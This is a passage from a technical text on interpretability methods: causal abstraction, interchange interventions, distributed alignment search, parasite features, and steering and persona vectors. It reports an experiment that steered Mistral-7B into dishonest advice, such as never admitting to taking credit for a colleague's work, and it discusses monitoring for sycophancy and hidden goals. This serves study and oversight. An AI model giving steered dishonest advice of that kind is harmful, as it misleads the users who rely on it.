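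Shabalin and Piotrowski found evidence that something like this happens in real models. They used cosine similarity to compare how an MLP in Gemma and its transcoder respond to small changes in the input. The whole transcoder scored about 0.3, and so did the features that match neurons when tested alone. The remaining features scored about 0.05. They help predict the MLP's output on ordinary text but hardly reflect how the MLP computes it, at least by this measure, which covers only small changes.

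Activations alone aren't enough to choose the features, so it is sensible to include information about later layers, for example by favouring features with few connections between layers. Different ways of dividing an activation may be closely related, in which case finding any one of them is progress, but the instability across seeds is a reason to doubt this.

The weights aren't enough either. A classifier that separates A from B may be safe or dangerous depending on what A and B are, and researchers can't learn what they are from the weights without knowing which inputs the model receives. Activations on real text supply this information, so researchers need both activations and weights.

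### Who did what to whom

Language models can tell "cats chase dogs" from "dogs chase cats". If an activation were only a sum of concept directions, the two sentences should produce the same activation, because addition ignores order. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) tested an older proposal from cognitive science, the tensor product representation, which combines each filler, such as "cats", with a role, such as subject, and then adds the results.

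Let cats be (2, 5) and dogs (1, 3). Their sum is (3, 8) whichever is the subject. Let the subject role be (1, 0) and the object role (0, 1). The tensor product multiplies every entry of the filler by every entry of the role. In "cats chase dogs", cats as subject gives a table with rows (2, 0) and (5, 0), and dogs as object gives rows (0, 1) and (0, 3). The sum has rows (2, 1) and (5, 3), and its first column, (2, 5), is the vector for cats, the subject. In "dogs chase cats", the rows of the sum are (1, 2) and (3, 5), and the first column, (1, 3), is the vector for dogs.

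In a real network, this structure could be stretched or rotated so that nobody would see it in the numbers. McCoy and colleagues therefore fit the formula

encoding = W(f₁⊗r₁ + f₂⊗r₂ + …) + b,

where f is a filler, r is its role, ⊗ is the tensor product, and W and b convert the table into a vector of the right size. They train all of these to match the network's own vectors as closely as possible. They then put the formula's vector into the network in place of the original and check whether the output stays the same.

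The method worked on small networks trained to manipulate lists and on seven language models, including Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-2 XL. The most detailed tests used GPT-OSS-20b on arithmetic, logic, code and language, and the replacement changed the model's behaviour only slightly. The structure can also be edited. For "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", moving "clever" from the subject to the object made the model behave as if the lawyer were the clever one.

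A model could get the same results with a separate direction for every pair, such as "cats as subject". With 10,000 words and three roles, that would take 30,000 directions, while separate vectors for fillers and roles would total only 10,003. McCoy and colleagues tested for this by fitting the formula to sentences in which "scientist" appeared but was never the subject. The formula still worked when "scientist" was the subject, which is hard to explain if each pair has its own unrelated direction.

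This is the best evidence so far that some representations have parts with an internal order. But researchers have to propose the roles in advance, and the roles are fairly obvious in the four domains. They would be much less obvious in a conversation about whether to confess to cheating. Even when a formula fits well, other formulas might fit equally well.

### Dividing the weights

Some researchers divide the weights instead of the activations, because the weights stay the same for every input. They write a weight matrix as a sum of simple components, each of which reads one direction and writes another. Suppose a component reads (0, 1) and writes (2, 0). For the activation (3, 4), it reads 4 and adds (8, 0) to the output. For (3, 0), it reads 0 and adds nothing, so removing it makes no difference. Researchers train the components so that they add up to the original weights but only a few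 matter on any one input.

Linsefors argues against superposition in neurons by citing a result from VPD, Goodfire's method of this kind. VPD found fewer active MLP components than neurons, whereas a model that packed many computations into shared neurons should have more. The argument depends on VPD having found all the components. Choosing components according to the inputs they are needed for also makes them depend on the data again, so this approach only partly avoids the problem with activations.

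Weights can also mislead. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) explains that even perfect features would have to communicate through a residual stream with too few dimensions to keep them separate. In the earlier example with three concepts in two dimensions, a later neuron that reads the second concept also receives −0.5 from the first, even if the model has no use for that link. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many links between features went unused across millions of tokens because the two features were never active together. Someone who read only the weights might mistake such links for part of a mechanism.

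### Matching the unit to the question

The right unit depends on what researchers want to know. For a concept they can already label, a single direction is usually enough, and a sparse autoencoder is unlikely to do better. A concept whose values form a cycle, such as the months, needs a subspace with more than one dimension. To find out which part of an MLP caused an effect, researchers should start with neurons, particularly in the middle and later layers, and examine both what makes the neurons fire and what they add to the residual stream. Sparse autoencoders and transcoders are more useful for finding specific concepts that nobody thought to label, provided the features reappear when training is repeated with a different seed. Roles and fillers are the appropriate units for studying how a model represents who did what to whom. Weight components are the natural unit for a mechanism that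 should hold on unfamiliar inputs, although the methods for finding them are still new.

An important result is worth repeating with a second kind of unit. If a direction and a group of neurons both point to the same mechanism, the result is less likely to be a product of how the researcher divided the activation. If the result appears with only one unit, the researcher should say so and explain why it might not appear with the other.

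## Testing whether the model uses what was read

A model that completes "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin" may first work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas. Or it may have learned to associate "Dallas" and "capital" with "Austin" directly. A lens that shows "Texas" in the middle layers makes the two-step account more likely but doesn't prove it.

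Researchers can test this by replacing only the part of the activation that seems to encode Texas. If they put in the corresponding part from a prompt about a Californian city and the model then answers "Sacramento", the model probably uses that part to find the capital. The swaps in the J-space were tests of this kind. Such tests need a clear rule for what counts as success, and a good score can still be misleading.

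### Causal abstraction

The causal abstraction framework defines what it means for a network to carry out a simpler procedure. The researcher writes the procedure as a causal model, a small set of named variables with rules for computing each one from the others. For the Dallas prompt, the variables could be the city, what the question asks for, the state and the answer. One rule looks up the state that contains the city, and another looks up the answer from the state and what the question asks for.

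The researcher then proposes an alignment, which assigns each variable to a part of the network's activations and translates those activations into the variable's values. For example, it might assign the state to two directions in a middle layer at the token "Dallas".

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, count the causal model as an abstraction of the network if, for every input and every intervention,

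translation of (network after the intervention) = causal model after (translation of the intervention).

Setting the state to California in the causal model changes the answer to Sacramento, so setting the two directions to their value for California must make the network answer "Sacramento" too. When the causal model predicts no change, the network's answer must also stay the same. For example, replacing the value for Dallas with the one for Houston should leave the answer as "Austin", since both cities are in Texas.

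Each variable also needs its own part of the activations. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even if a network and a causal model agree under all the matching interventions, this may not show where the network represents each variable.

### Interchange interventions

Nobody knows in advance which activation values represent California, so researchers copy them from another prompt. This is an interchange intervention, which is activation patching restricted to the part of the activation aligned with one variable. The base prompt, here the one about Dallas, receives the values from the source prompt, such as "The capital of the state containing Oakland is". For this pair, the causal model predicts "Sacramento".

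Interchange accuracy is the share of pairs for which the network gives the predicted answer. If an experimenter tried 100 pairs of cities in different states and the answer changed as predicted for 70 of them, the accuracy would be 70%. The definition of causal abstraction requires 100%, but large models rarely reach it. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), which sets out the general theory, therefore uses interchange accuracy to measure how well the causal model approximates the network.

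With only 100 pairs, sampling error alone means the true figure could be anywhere from about 61% to 79%. The score also depends on the mix of pairs. If 40 of the 100 sources had been cities in the same state as the base, a swap with no effect would have scored 40%. A score of 70% would then mean that the answer changed correctly in only 30 of the 60 pairs where it should have changed.

As with the swap of "spider" for "ant", the experimenter may have copied the finished answer instead of the intermediate step, because the source prompt about Oakland leads to "Sacramento" on its own. A better source prompt is "The largest city in the state containing Oakland is", which leads to "Los Angeles". The base prompt should then produce "Sacramento" if the copied part encodes the state and "Los Angeles" if it encodes the answer.

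The part could still encode the city, because a later layer could look up the state from "Oakland". Geiger and colleagues ran into a similar problem with a language model that judged whether one sentence implies another, where the two sentences differed in a single word, such as "dog" and "mammal". They found a part of the activations that reached 100% interchange accuracy for whether the first word implies the second. But they could split that part into one representation for each word, so the model had apparently stored only the two words there, not yet their relation. They also reached 100% in a small network that judged whether two pairs of objects were both equal or both unequal, but in that network the part for "these two are equal" did not split into the separate objects.

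For the Dallas prompt, an experimenter could swap the part thought to represent Texas between a prompt about Dallas and one about Houston, and then ask about something that differs between the two cities, such as which river runs through them. If the answer changes, the part encodes more than the state.

Even when a causal model gets a perfect score, other models may fit just as well. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) describes methods that start from a chosen algorithm and then search the network for it, but more than one algorithm can pass. If every prompt asks for a capital, a variable for "the capital of this area" predicts the same results as a variable for the state. Questions about governors or largest cities would distinguish the two variables.

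### The Dallas prompt in Claude

Anthropic's 2025 study of attribution graphs traced this prompt in Claude 3.5 Haiku. An attribution graph shows which features influenced which others on one prompt. To build it, the team replaced the model's MLPs with a kind of transcoder whose features can write to several later layers. They added an error term to correct for what the transcoder missed on that prompt, and held the attention weights at their original values. With those weights fixed, the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier features and error terms.

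In a made-up example, a feature that promotes "Austin" receives 2.0 from features for Texas, 0.9 from features for naming a capital, 0.6 directly from features for Dallas and 0.5 from the error term. The total is 4.0, so an eighth of this feature's input is unexplained.

The real graph had the same general form. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to promote "Austin". The Dallas features also promoted "Austin" directly, so both accounts of how the model answers are partly right.

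The graph describes the substitute for the MLPs, which might work differently from the MLPs themselves, so the team tested the graph's explanation on the original model. They suppressed the Texas features and activated features from a prompt about California, and Claude answered "Sacramento". Features for Georgia led to "Atlanta", and those for the Byzantine Empire to "Constantinople". The team had to activate features more strongly for places that aren't US states, perhaps because these fit less naturally into a question about a state. Since the team chose the strengths instead of copying them from the other prompts, the experiment is closer to steering than to a strict interchange intervention. But the effect is specific enough to be good evidence that Claude uses a representation of Texas to answer the question.

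The team found the graphs satisfying for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases are mostly successes. Even in those, the graphs capture only a fraction of the computation. When the transcoder replaced the MLPs without any error terms, the resulting model produced the same next token as the original in only about half of cases. The graphs also leave out why attention heads attend where they do, which can be the most important step. The Dallas result is convincing for that prompt, but it doesn't show that researchers could trace an arbitrary prompt equally well.

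### Distributed alignment search

The Anthropic team relied on a feature dictionary they had already trained. Geiger and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which doesn't need a dictionary. To find where a variable is encoded, it searches for directions that make interchange interventions have the effects the causal model predicts.

An example with only two neurons shows how this works. Say the base prompt, which asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, gives the activation (−5, 10). The source prompt, which asks for the largest city in the state containing Oakland, gives (5, −10). The network represents the state and the question along directions that mix the two neurons:

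state = 0.6 × first neuron + 0.8 × second neuron

question = −0.8 × first neuron + 0.6 × second neuron

The base then has a state reading of −3 + 8 = 5 and a question reading of 4 + 6 = 10. The source has a state reading of −5 and a question reading of −10. A positive state reading means Texas and a negative one means California. A positive question reading means capital and a negative one means largest city.

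Copying the first neuron from the source gives neuron values of (5, 10), with readings of (11, 2), so the network still answers "Austin". Copying the second gives (−5, −10), with readings of (−11, −2), so the network answers "Los Angeles". Neither swap produces "Sacramento". The experimenter can instead rotate both activations into the state and question readings, copy only the state, and rotate back. This changes the base readings from (5, 10) to (−5, 10), which correspond to neuron values of (−11, 2), and the network answers "Sacramento".

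In a real model, nobody knows the right rotation, so DAS learns it. The researcher chooses a layer, a token position and the number of dimensions to swap, and starts from a random rotation. For each training pair, the program runs the model on the base and the source, rotates both activations, copies the chosen dimensions, rotates back and finishes the base run. It then computes

loss = −ln(probability of the answer that the causal model predicts).

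If the model gives "Sacramento" a probability of 0.25 after the swap, the loss is 1.39, and at 0.8 it is 0.22. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation to lower this loss over many pairs but doesn't change the model's weights. Finally, the researcher measures interchange accuracy on pairs that the search didn't use.

Choosing the number of dimensions takes trial and error. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes Boundless DAS, a version of DAS that learns both the rotation and the number of dimensions to swap.

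DAS is powerful because it directly optimises what interchange accuracy measures. This is also its main weakness, because the search can select directions that produce the predicted answers even if the model doesn't normally use them that way.

### Benchmark results

MIB, by Mueller and colleagues, has a track for comparing methods of finding causal variables. Its five tasks are the indirect-object prompts, simple multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, the easy ARC science questions, two-digit addition, and questions about the country, continent and language of a city. For each task, the team supplied a causal model and pairs of prompts, and kept only the prompts the tested model answered correctly.

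For the multiple-choice questions, the causal model first finds the position of the right answer and then fetches the letter at that position. Suppose the base question labels its options A to D and the right answer is D, while the source question labels its options M, N, P and Q and the right answer is N. Swapping in the source's position should make the model answer "B", the second option in the base, while swapping in the source's answer letter should make it answer "N".

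For addition, the variable is whether to carry a one into the tens column. The base 17 + 25 needs a carry, and the source 30 + 47 doesn't. After the swap, the model should answer 32 instead of 42.

The team compared DAS with four other ways of choosing what to swap. The simplest copies the whole activation. The other three each start with a fixed set of parts and learn which ones to copy. The parts are the entries of the activation, its principal components (the perpendicular directions along which activations vary most) or the features of a sparse autoencoder. The table gives interchange accuracy (%) for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over layers, with the best layer's accuracy in brackets.

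| What the method swaps | Position of the right option | Carry in addition | Country of a city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions found by DAS | 78 (93) | 52 (66) | 54 (61) |
| Selected entries | 57 (66) | 52 (64) | 52 (61) |
| Selected principal components | 65 (76) | 47 (61) | 51 (57) |
| Selected autoencoder features | 56 (66) | 41 (60) | 51 (55) |
| Whole activation | 49 (69) | 35 (46) | 48 (53) |

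The clearest success is in the position column. Copying the whole activation moves the position and the answer together, while DAS can move the position almost by itself in the best layer. For the final answer letter, copying the whole activation scores 100% in the best layer, but this is unimpressive because the activation already contains the finished answer at that layer.

The carry results are much weaker. A quarter of the benchmark's addition pairs are designed to need no change, so a swap with no effect would score about 25%. Gemma 2 2B averaged 30–33% with every method, which the team regards as chance level, and it sees only faint signs of success in Llama. Either these models don't use a carry variable or none of the methods found it.

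The results for cities give reason for caution about the Dallas example. A city's country is about as simple a fact as its state, yet DAS got only 61% in its best layer. One reason may be that the model stores a city's country, continent and language in overlapping directions, so changing one disturbs the others.

Later in 2025, a shared task invited outside teams to improve on these scores. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that only one team entered this track, with two versions of DAS that add non-linear steps. On the country of a city, both versions averaged 70% in Llama, compared with 58% for ordinary DAS in the same evaluation. In the best layer, the simpler version scored 79% and ordinary DAS 64%. The simpler version didn't help with the carry variable (53% against 54%), and the team submitted no carry result for the more flexible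 version.

Arad and colleagues call for more controls before anyone concludes that these versions find variables in the model. A flexible enough method could learn to compute the variable on its own, just as a large probe can compute a product that the model never computed.

### Backup copies

A model may hold the same information in several places, which makes both deletion and swapping hard to interpret. For example, later layers might read the state, Texas, from two copies, one at "Dallas" and one at "is", with each copy adding 3 points to the score of the matching capital. Austin then normally gets 6 and Sacramento 0. Deleting one copy leaves Austin ahead by 3 to 0, so the copy looks unnecessary. Swapping one copy for California gives a tie at 3 to 3, so interchange accuracy is poor. Swapping both gives Sacramento 6 and Austin 0. An experimenter who tested one copy at a time might conclude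 that the model doesn't use either.

Some backups also become active only when another component fails, as the spare name movers did in GPT-2 small. Interchange interventions are probably less prone to this problem than deletion, because the component still holds a normal value. Researchers can guard against backups in general by swapping a variable at several layers and positions at once, and they should treat a failed swap at a single place as inconclusive.

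### Activations that ordinary text never produces

An interchange intervention may create an activation with values that never occur together. The part that encodes the U.S. state now represents California, but the rest still represents Dallas. Later layers might then behave in a way they never would on real text.

A later neuron might add the strengths of "Dallas" and "California", subtract 3, and output the result if it is positive. If the strengths are 2 and 0 on prompts about Dallas, and 0 and 2 on prompts about Oakland, the neuron doesn't fire on either. After the swap they are 2 and 2, and the neuron outputs 1. If that output promotes "Sacramento", the experiment succeeds through a route that the model doesn't otherwise use.

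*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) distinguishes harmless interventions from pernicious ones. Harmless interventions produce activations that are unusual only in directions that don't affect later layers, while pernicious ones activate something that is inactive in the model's normal computation.

Rejecting every unusual activation would be too strict, because the experiment is meant to break the usual link between Dallas and Texas. But researchers can check how far the new activation lies from those that real prompts produce, and compare that with the usual distance between real ones. They can also look for text that naturally places Dallas in California, such as "Imagine that Dallas were in California". If later layers respond to the swap much as they do to that sentence, the result is easier to believe. Copying values from real prompts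 is generally safer than amplifying features until the answer changes.

### Maps that do the model's work

DAS uses a rotation, which assumes that the model represents each variable along straight directions. Causal abstraction doesn't require this, and some representations may well be curved. Replacing the rotation with a flexible, invertible non-linear map would remove this assumption, but such a map can make almost any network appear to implement almost any algorithm.

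In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove this under five assumptions. The two most important are that different inputs always produce different activations and that, for each possible output, every layer has some activation that leads to it. The other three are that the inputs are countable, that the network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, and that it solves the task on ordinary inputs.

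Roughly, the map can use an activation as a label for the prompt that produced it. It can learn to return an activation that makes the model output "Sacramento" when the input activation belongs to the Dallas prompt and the state comes from the Oakland prompt. The map then contains the facts that Oakland is in California and that California's capital is Sacramento. The model only has to produce a different activation for each prompt and turn the map's activation into a word.

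The team showed that ordinary training can find such maps. They used Pythia models and indirect-object prompts, with one variable for whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. A non-linear map reached 100% interchange accuracy on models with random weights, which can't do the task. In the Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the most flexible map was nearly perfect throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000. The linear map's accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's performance.

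As a safeguard, researchers can run the same search on a copy of the model with random weights. If it scores about as well there, the score is little evidence of what the trained model learned. Researchers should also run this test when they use linear maps, since Sutter, Minder and colleagues found that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task itself.

Another safeguard is to test on new values. The non-linear map's accuracy was low when the training and test prompts used different names, which suggests that the map had memorised facts about particular names. In the Dallas example, researchers could train on cities in 40 states and test on cities in the other 10. A map that had found the model's own format for states should still work on those 10, where memorising which activation goes with which capital would not help.

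The simplest safeguard is to allow only linear maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) defends a version of this by noting that the only causal variables known at the time to be represented non-linearly were in small networks, not pretrained large language models. The argument is reasonable but partly circular, because researchers who search only with linear maps are unlikely to find non-linear variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues recommend deciding case by case. When there is no good reason to expect a linear representation, they see no principled way yet to choose between a simple map and an accurate one.

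### The subspace illusion

Linear maps can also mislead. In 2024, Makelov and others described an illusion in which an interchange intervention works by combining two directions that are unrelated in the model's normal computation. Activations along one direction differ between the prompts, but later layers ignore them. Activations along the other could change the output, but they are always zero on real prompts.

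Suppose an activation has one number for each direction. Prompts about Texas give (1, 0) and prompts about California give (−1, 0). Later layers respond only to the second number, and a negative value there promotes "Sacramento". Since the second number is always 0, this layer contributes nothing to the answer, and the model must find the capital in some other way.

Now suppose DAS finds the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71). The projection is 0.71 for Texas and −0.71 for California, so the swap lowers it by 1.41. Subtracting 1.41 × (0.71, 0.71) from (1, 0) gives (0, −1). The second number is now negative, and the model answers "Sacramento", even though it never uses this layer to represent the state.

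Copying the whole activation reveals the problem in this example. It changes (1, 0) to (−1, 0), so the second number stays at 0 and the answer doesn't change. When swapping one direction has a strong effect and swapping everything has none, something is probably wrong. In a real model, other parts of the activation may make this comparison harder to interpret, so it helps to remove the component that later layers ignore and see whether the effect disappears.

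Wu and others replied that a result isn't necessarily false just because it uses a direction with a component that later layers ignore. A model might represent Texas as (1, 1) and California as (−1, −1), while later layers read only the second number. The diagonal is then the real representation, even though the first number has no effect. Copying the value along the diagonal would change the answer in the same way as copying the whole activation. The reply seems right, so researchers have to check how the prompts vary instead of rejecting every direction with an ignored component.

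### Parasite features

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, argue that the problem extends well beyond directions that are normally zero. A search can link any direction that separates the prompts to any direction that changes the output, even if the model uses both for other things. They call the result a parasite feature.

To demonstrate it, they searched Pythia 1B for a rule that English doesn't have: masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. Under this rule, "The man next to the counter" would continue with "is" and "The woman next to the counter" with "are". The model doesn't follow this rule, but it does represent gender, and it can make verbs singular or plural. The search linked the two, so that swapping the supposed variable changed the verb.

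The map used for the swap was slightly more flexible than a rotation. A rotation requires the swap to read and write along the same direction, while this map allows the two directions to differ. In the example with (1, 0) for Texas and (−1, 0) for California, it could read along (1, 0.1) and write along (0, 10). Swapping Texas for California changes the reading from 1 to −1, so the swap adds −2 × (0, 10) to (1, 0), which gives (1, −20). The first number still indicates Texas, but the second now strongly promotes "Sacramento".

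They prove that such a linear map exists whenever the prompts form tight enough groups along one direction and another direction controls the output. They prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

This matters for MIB because the same type of map succeeded on the carry variable in Llama 3.1 8B, where rotations had mostly failed. The map would have looked like a breakthrough on interchange accuracy alone, but removing the two dimensions it had found lowered the model's accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing two random dimensions left it at 99.12% on average. The team could also link the direction that separates sums with and without a carry to adding or subtracting amounts other than 10, which no real carry would do.

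The removal test isn't conclusive, because a backup could have taken over, so the team also moved activations to many points in the two dimensions and recorded what the model did at each. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, prompts with singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions where the model favors singular and plural verbs, respectively. For the carry variable, the direction that separated the prompts was perpendicular to the one that changed the answer, so the difference between the two kinds of sum had no effect on the answer until the swap linked it to the answer.

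Researchers can apply these checks to any claimed variable. If a model uses a part of its activations to represent the state, prompts about Texas should already give that part values at which the model favours "Austin", and removing that part along with any copies should make the model worse at finding capitals. Researchers can also run the search on an absurd rule, such as one that gives Paris as the capital of Texas. If the search succeeds just as well there, its success with Sacramento is little evidence that the model uses what the search found.

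Llama may still use a carry variable when it adds. Sutter, Yao and colleagues note that the model could represent the carry non-linearly, in a form that neither a rotation nor their own map would find. Finding it would require a more flexible map, but such a map is also more likely to find variables that the model doesn't have.

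## Connecting a middle-layer finding to whole answers and capabilities

Replacing Claude's internal representation of Texas with that of California changes one word of its answer, from "Austin" to "Sacramento". Most of the behaviour that worries people spans much more text. A model that flatters a user or hides a goal does so over hundreds of tokens, and usually no single token reveals it.

Arithmetic provides part of the link between a middle-layer representation and a long answer. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum. Suppose that adding a vector to a middle layer changes the log-probability of the first token by Δ₁, the second by Δ₂ and so on, with the preceding text held fixed. Then

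ln(probability with the vector / probability without it) = Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_N.

A vector can make a whole answer much more likely while barely changing the probability of most of its tokens. If it raises log-probability by an average of 0.05 nats per token, a typical token becomes about 5% more likely. Over 200 tokens the increases add up to 10 nats, which makes the whole answer about 22,000 times as likely.

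The vector can affect the hundredth token in several ways. The experimenter may still be adding it at that position, or attention heads may read activations that it altered earlier. The text already generated can also sustain the behaviour, since a reply that begins "No, you should not" will probably go on to give reasons. To distinguish these, an experimenter can stop adding the vector after ten tokens. If the behaviour continues, the experimenter can recompute the activations for those ten tokens from the text alone. If the behaviour then stops, it depended on the altered activations, and if it still continues, the text was enough to sustain it.

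### From pairs of prompts to a steering vector

*Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) set out the usual procedure for finding a trait's vector. The survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) divides representation engineering into reading, which finds the representation, and control, which changes it.

Reading starts with pairs of prompts that differ in the trait. For example, one prompt might request honesty and the other dishonesty, with the same question and answer after each request. Golechha and Dao cut each answer off after its first token, then after its second, and so on, and recorded the last token's activation each time. A 30-token answer therefore gives 30 pairs of activations per layer. Subtracting one activation in a pair from the other removes most of what the prompts have in common, including the topic.

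Suppose three pairs give the differences (3, 1), (3, −1) and (6, 0). Their first principal component, the direction along which they vary most, is (1, 0). This calculation gives only a line, so the researcher has to check the pairs to see which direction along it corresponds to honesty. The average difference, (4, 0), points the same way here, and many researchers use this simpler method instead.

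Control adds a multiple of the direction d to the activation h while the model writes:

h′ = h + αd.

A negative α pushes the model away from the trait. The researcher chooses α by trial and error, because a small value may do nothing and a large one can garble the text.

In an extreme example, Anthropic researchers fixed a sparse-autoencoder feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet at ten times its usual maximum activation. The model then brought up the bridge in every conversation and, when asked about its physical form, answered that it was the bridge. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, count this as evidence that the model uses the feature. The result shows that the feature can influence whole answers. But ordinary text never produces activations that strong, so the result is weak evidence of how much the feature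 contributes to a normal answer.

### The 2024 dishonesty experiment

Golechha and Dao applied the recipe to Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small, older chat model. They computed a dishonesty direction for each of its 32 layers. Directions from neighbouring layers were similar, and those from the last ten layers were very similar. They then added the layer 15 direction at every token position while the model answered 20 questions written by ChatGPT. By their count, all 20 answers became dishonest. For example, when asked about taking credit for a colleague's work, the model normally advised the user to admit it, but with the direction added it advised the user never to admit it.

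A perfect score on 20 questions is compatible with a true success rate as low as 83%, and the questions were much alike. They also may not measure dishonesty, which Golechha and Dao define as output that contradicts what the model believes. Someone who advises you to keep quiet about a broken window may sincerely mean it, so the direction could encode concealment, or just bad advice. Factual questions that the model could answer correctly would have been a better test. At least one steered answer also made little sense. It told a user who had revealed a secret, "I don't have any powers."

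Golechha and Dao then tested whether the direction works by boosting dishonest-sounding words, by multiplying it by the unembedding matrix. The top token, "fake", got a probability of only 0.73%, followed by "secret" at 0.69% and fragments such as "ango" and "rub". Directions from other layers favoured words such as "sky" and "moon". They concluded that the direction doesn't work by boosting dishonest words.

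They may be right, but the test is weak. The probabilities depend on the vector's length, so only the ranking is informative. The top ten tokens include "fake", "secret" and "exagger". The test also applies a logit lens to a middle layer, so it leaves out everything the later layers do. A Jacobian lens would have been a fairer test, but nobody had introduced it yet.

Another possibility was that the vector only has to change the first word, after which the model would continue the lie by itself. To check, the researchers compared each token's log-probability with and without the vector. They conclude in the text that the model needs the vector throughout the answer, but they write in the figure caption that only a fraction of positions need it. Both could be partly true if the large differences occur at a few positions spread through the answer. But the comparison only measures how much the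 vector changes each token's log-probability. To find out whether the model would return to honesty without the vector, they would have had to stop adding it partway through the answer.

Finally, they patched activations from the steered run into an ordinary run and measured how much of the steering effect came back:

recovery = 1 − D(steered, patched) / D(steered, ordinary).

D is the KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of next-token probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. If patching lowers D from 2.0 to 1.8, the recovery is 0.1. Many attention heads contributed, but each very little. Patching two whole attention or MLP layers together recovered more than their separate effects would suggest, and layer 16 mattered most in these combinations. Patching one component at a time had missed this. Testing every pair of the model's 1,024 heads would have taken more than 500,000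 patches per prompt, so the researchers tested only pairs of layers.

Golechha and Dao say themselves that they were far from understanding how such representations form or how they affect long answers.

### Persona vectors

In 2025 Chen and others introduced persona vectors, steering directions for character traits. *VSPO* (2026) gives sycophancy, hallucination and harmfulness as examples, and reports that researchers have used the vectors to monitor shifts in a model's personality and to counter those shifts during or after training.

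Later studies of persona vectors measure whole answers more carefully. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) tested its vectors on 20 neutral prompts that it had not used to find them, with ten continuations per prompt. Another language model scored each continuation for the trait and for coherence, so garbled text would not count as successful steering.

A judge's rating can still differ from what the model does. For example, a model might write warmly about generosity but share little money. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) therefore measures a judge's rating of the trait, the projection of the activations onto the vector, and the model's actual choice, such as how much money it shares. *PERSONA* (2026) relies on a personality questionnaire. For most traits, it found correlations above 0.9 between steering strength and the model's scores, but a questionnaire measures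 only how the model describes itself.

Traits also differ in how easily they can be steered. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) found that the standard recipe couldn't extract a usable direction for some traits, but a vector from a related fine-tuned version of the model worked. Failing to find a direction is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks the trait. Whether a map of one model's traits carries over to other models is still an open question.

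Researchers in programmes including Anthropic's Fellows Program found a direction, the "Assistant Axis", linked to behaving like a helpful, professional assistant. Monitoring activity along this direction, which doesn't require steering the model, could indicate when it has slipped into another character.

Features that look alike can have different effects. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in a post in *Circuits Updates*, describe two features that both fire on the word "green". Suppressing the first changed a model's answer about the colour of grass to "Red", while suppressing the second had no effect on the answer. The second feature feeds mainly into features for colour codes, and suppressing it changed the answer to a question about the code for green. They then asked Claude Opus 4.7 to pick the feature that would steer an answer from groups of three to five similar ones. On a scale where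 0 is perfect and guessing averages 0.5, it scored 0.446 when given the usual descriptions and 0.355 when also told which later features each one feeds. This gain is modest, so researchers still have to test each feature by steering.

### Which sentences matter

Some parts of a long answer matter more than others. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) looked for the important sentences in 20 solutions that a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model wrote for hard maths problems. The solutions averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens.

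For each sentence, they had the model finish the solution 100 times with the sentence in place and 100 times from just before it. Among the runs from just before it, they kept those where the model wrote something with a different meaning. They then measured the KL divergence between the two sets of final answers. If 50% of the answers are right without the sentence and 90% are right with it, the divergence is

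0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51.

Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step had the largest effects. A simpler method, which interrupts the model after each sentence and prompts it for an answer, instead made calculations appear more important. But a calculation may be inevitable once the model has chosen a plan. One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first planned to multiply the number of digits, five, by four, which gives the wrong answer, 20, even if the multiplication is correct. The right answer is 19, because the leading 6 needs only three binary digits.

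Certain attention heads, mostly in later layers, concentrated on a few earlier sentences, which again tended to be about planning, checking or reconsidering. Removing these heads reduced accuracy more than removing random ones. However, the attention a sentence received from them had a correlation of only 0.22 with its effect on later sentences, so attention is a poor substitute for resampling.

Resampling can show where to look in a solution, though not what the model represents there. A researcher could use it to find the sentence where the solution changes course, read the middle layers just before that sentence, and swap the representation found there to see whether the plan changes. This works only when the model writes its reasoning down.

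Another approach summarises the activations over a whole turn of a conversation. In a later issue of *Circuits Updates*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) averaged the residual stream over all the tokens in a turn and trained a sparse autoencoder on the averages. If 50 features are active at each of 300 tokens, a token-level autoencoder gives 15,000 feature activations for the turn, while theirs gives 50. In one example, a model gave 95 as the highest number below 100 that doesn't contain a 9. The token-level features were mostly about digits and arithmetic, but the strongest turn-level feature was about wrong answers to number puzzles. A judge model chose the turn-level features as the better description of the turn 77% of the time. But when it had to pick the turn out of ten, it was right 74% of the time using the turn-level features and 95% using the token-level ones, so averaging loses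 some detail.

### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

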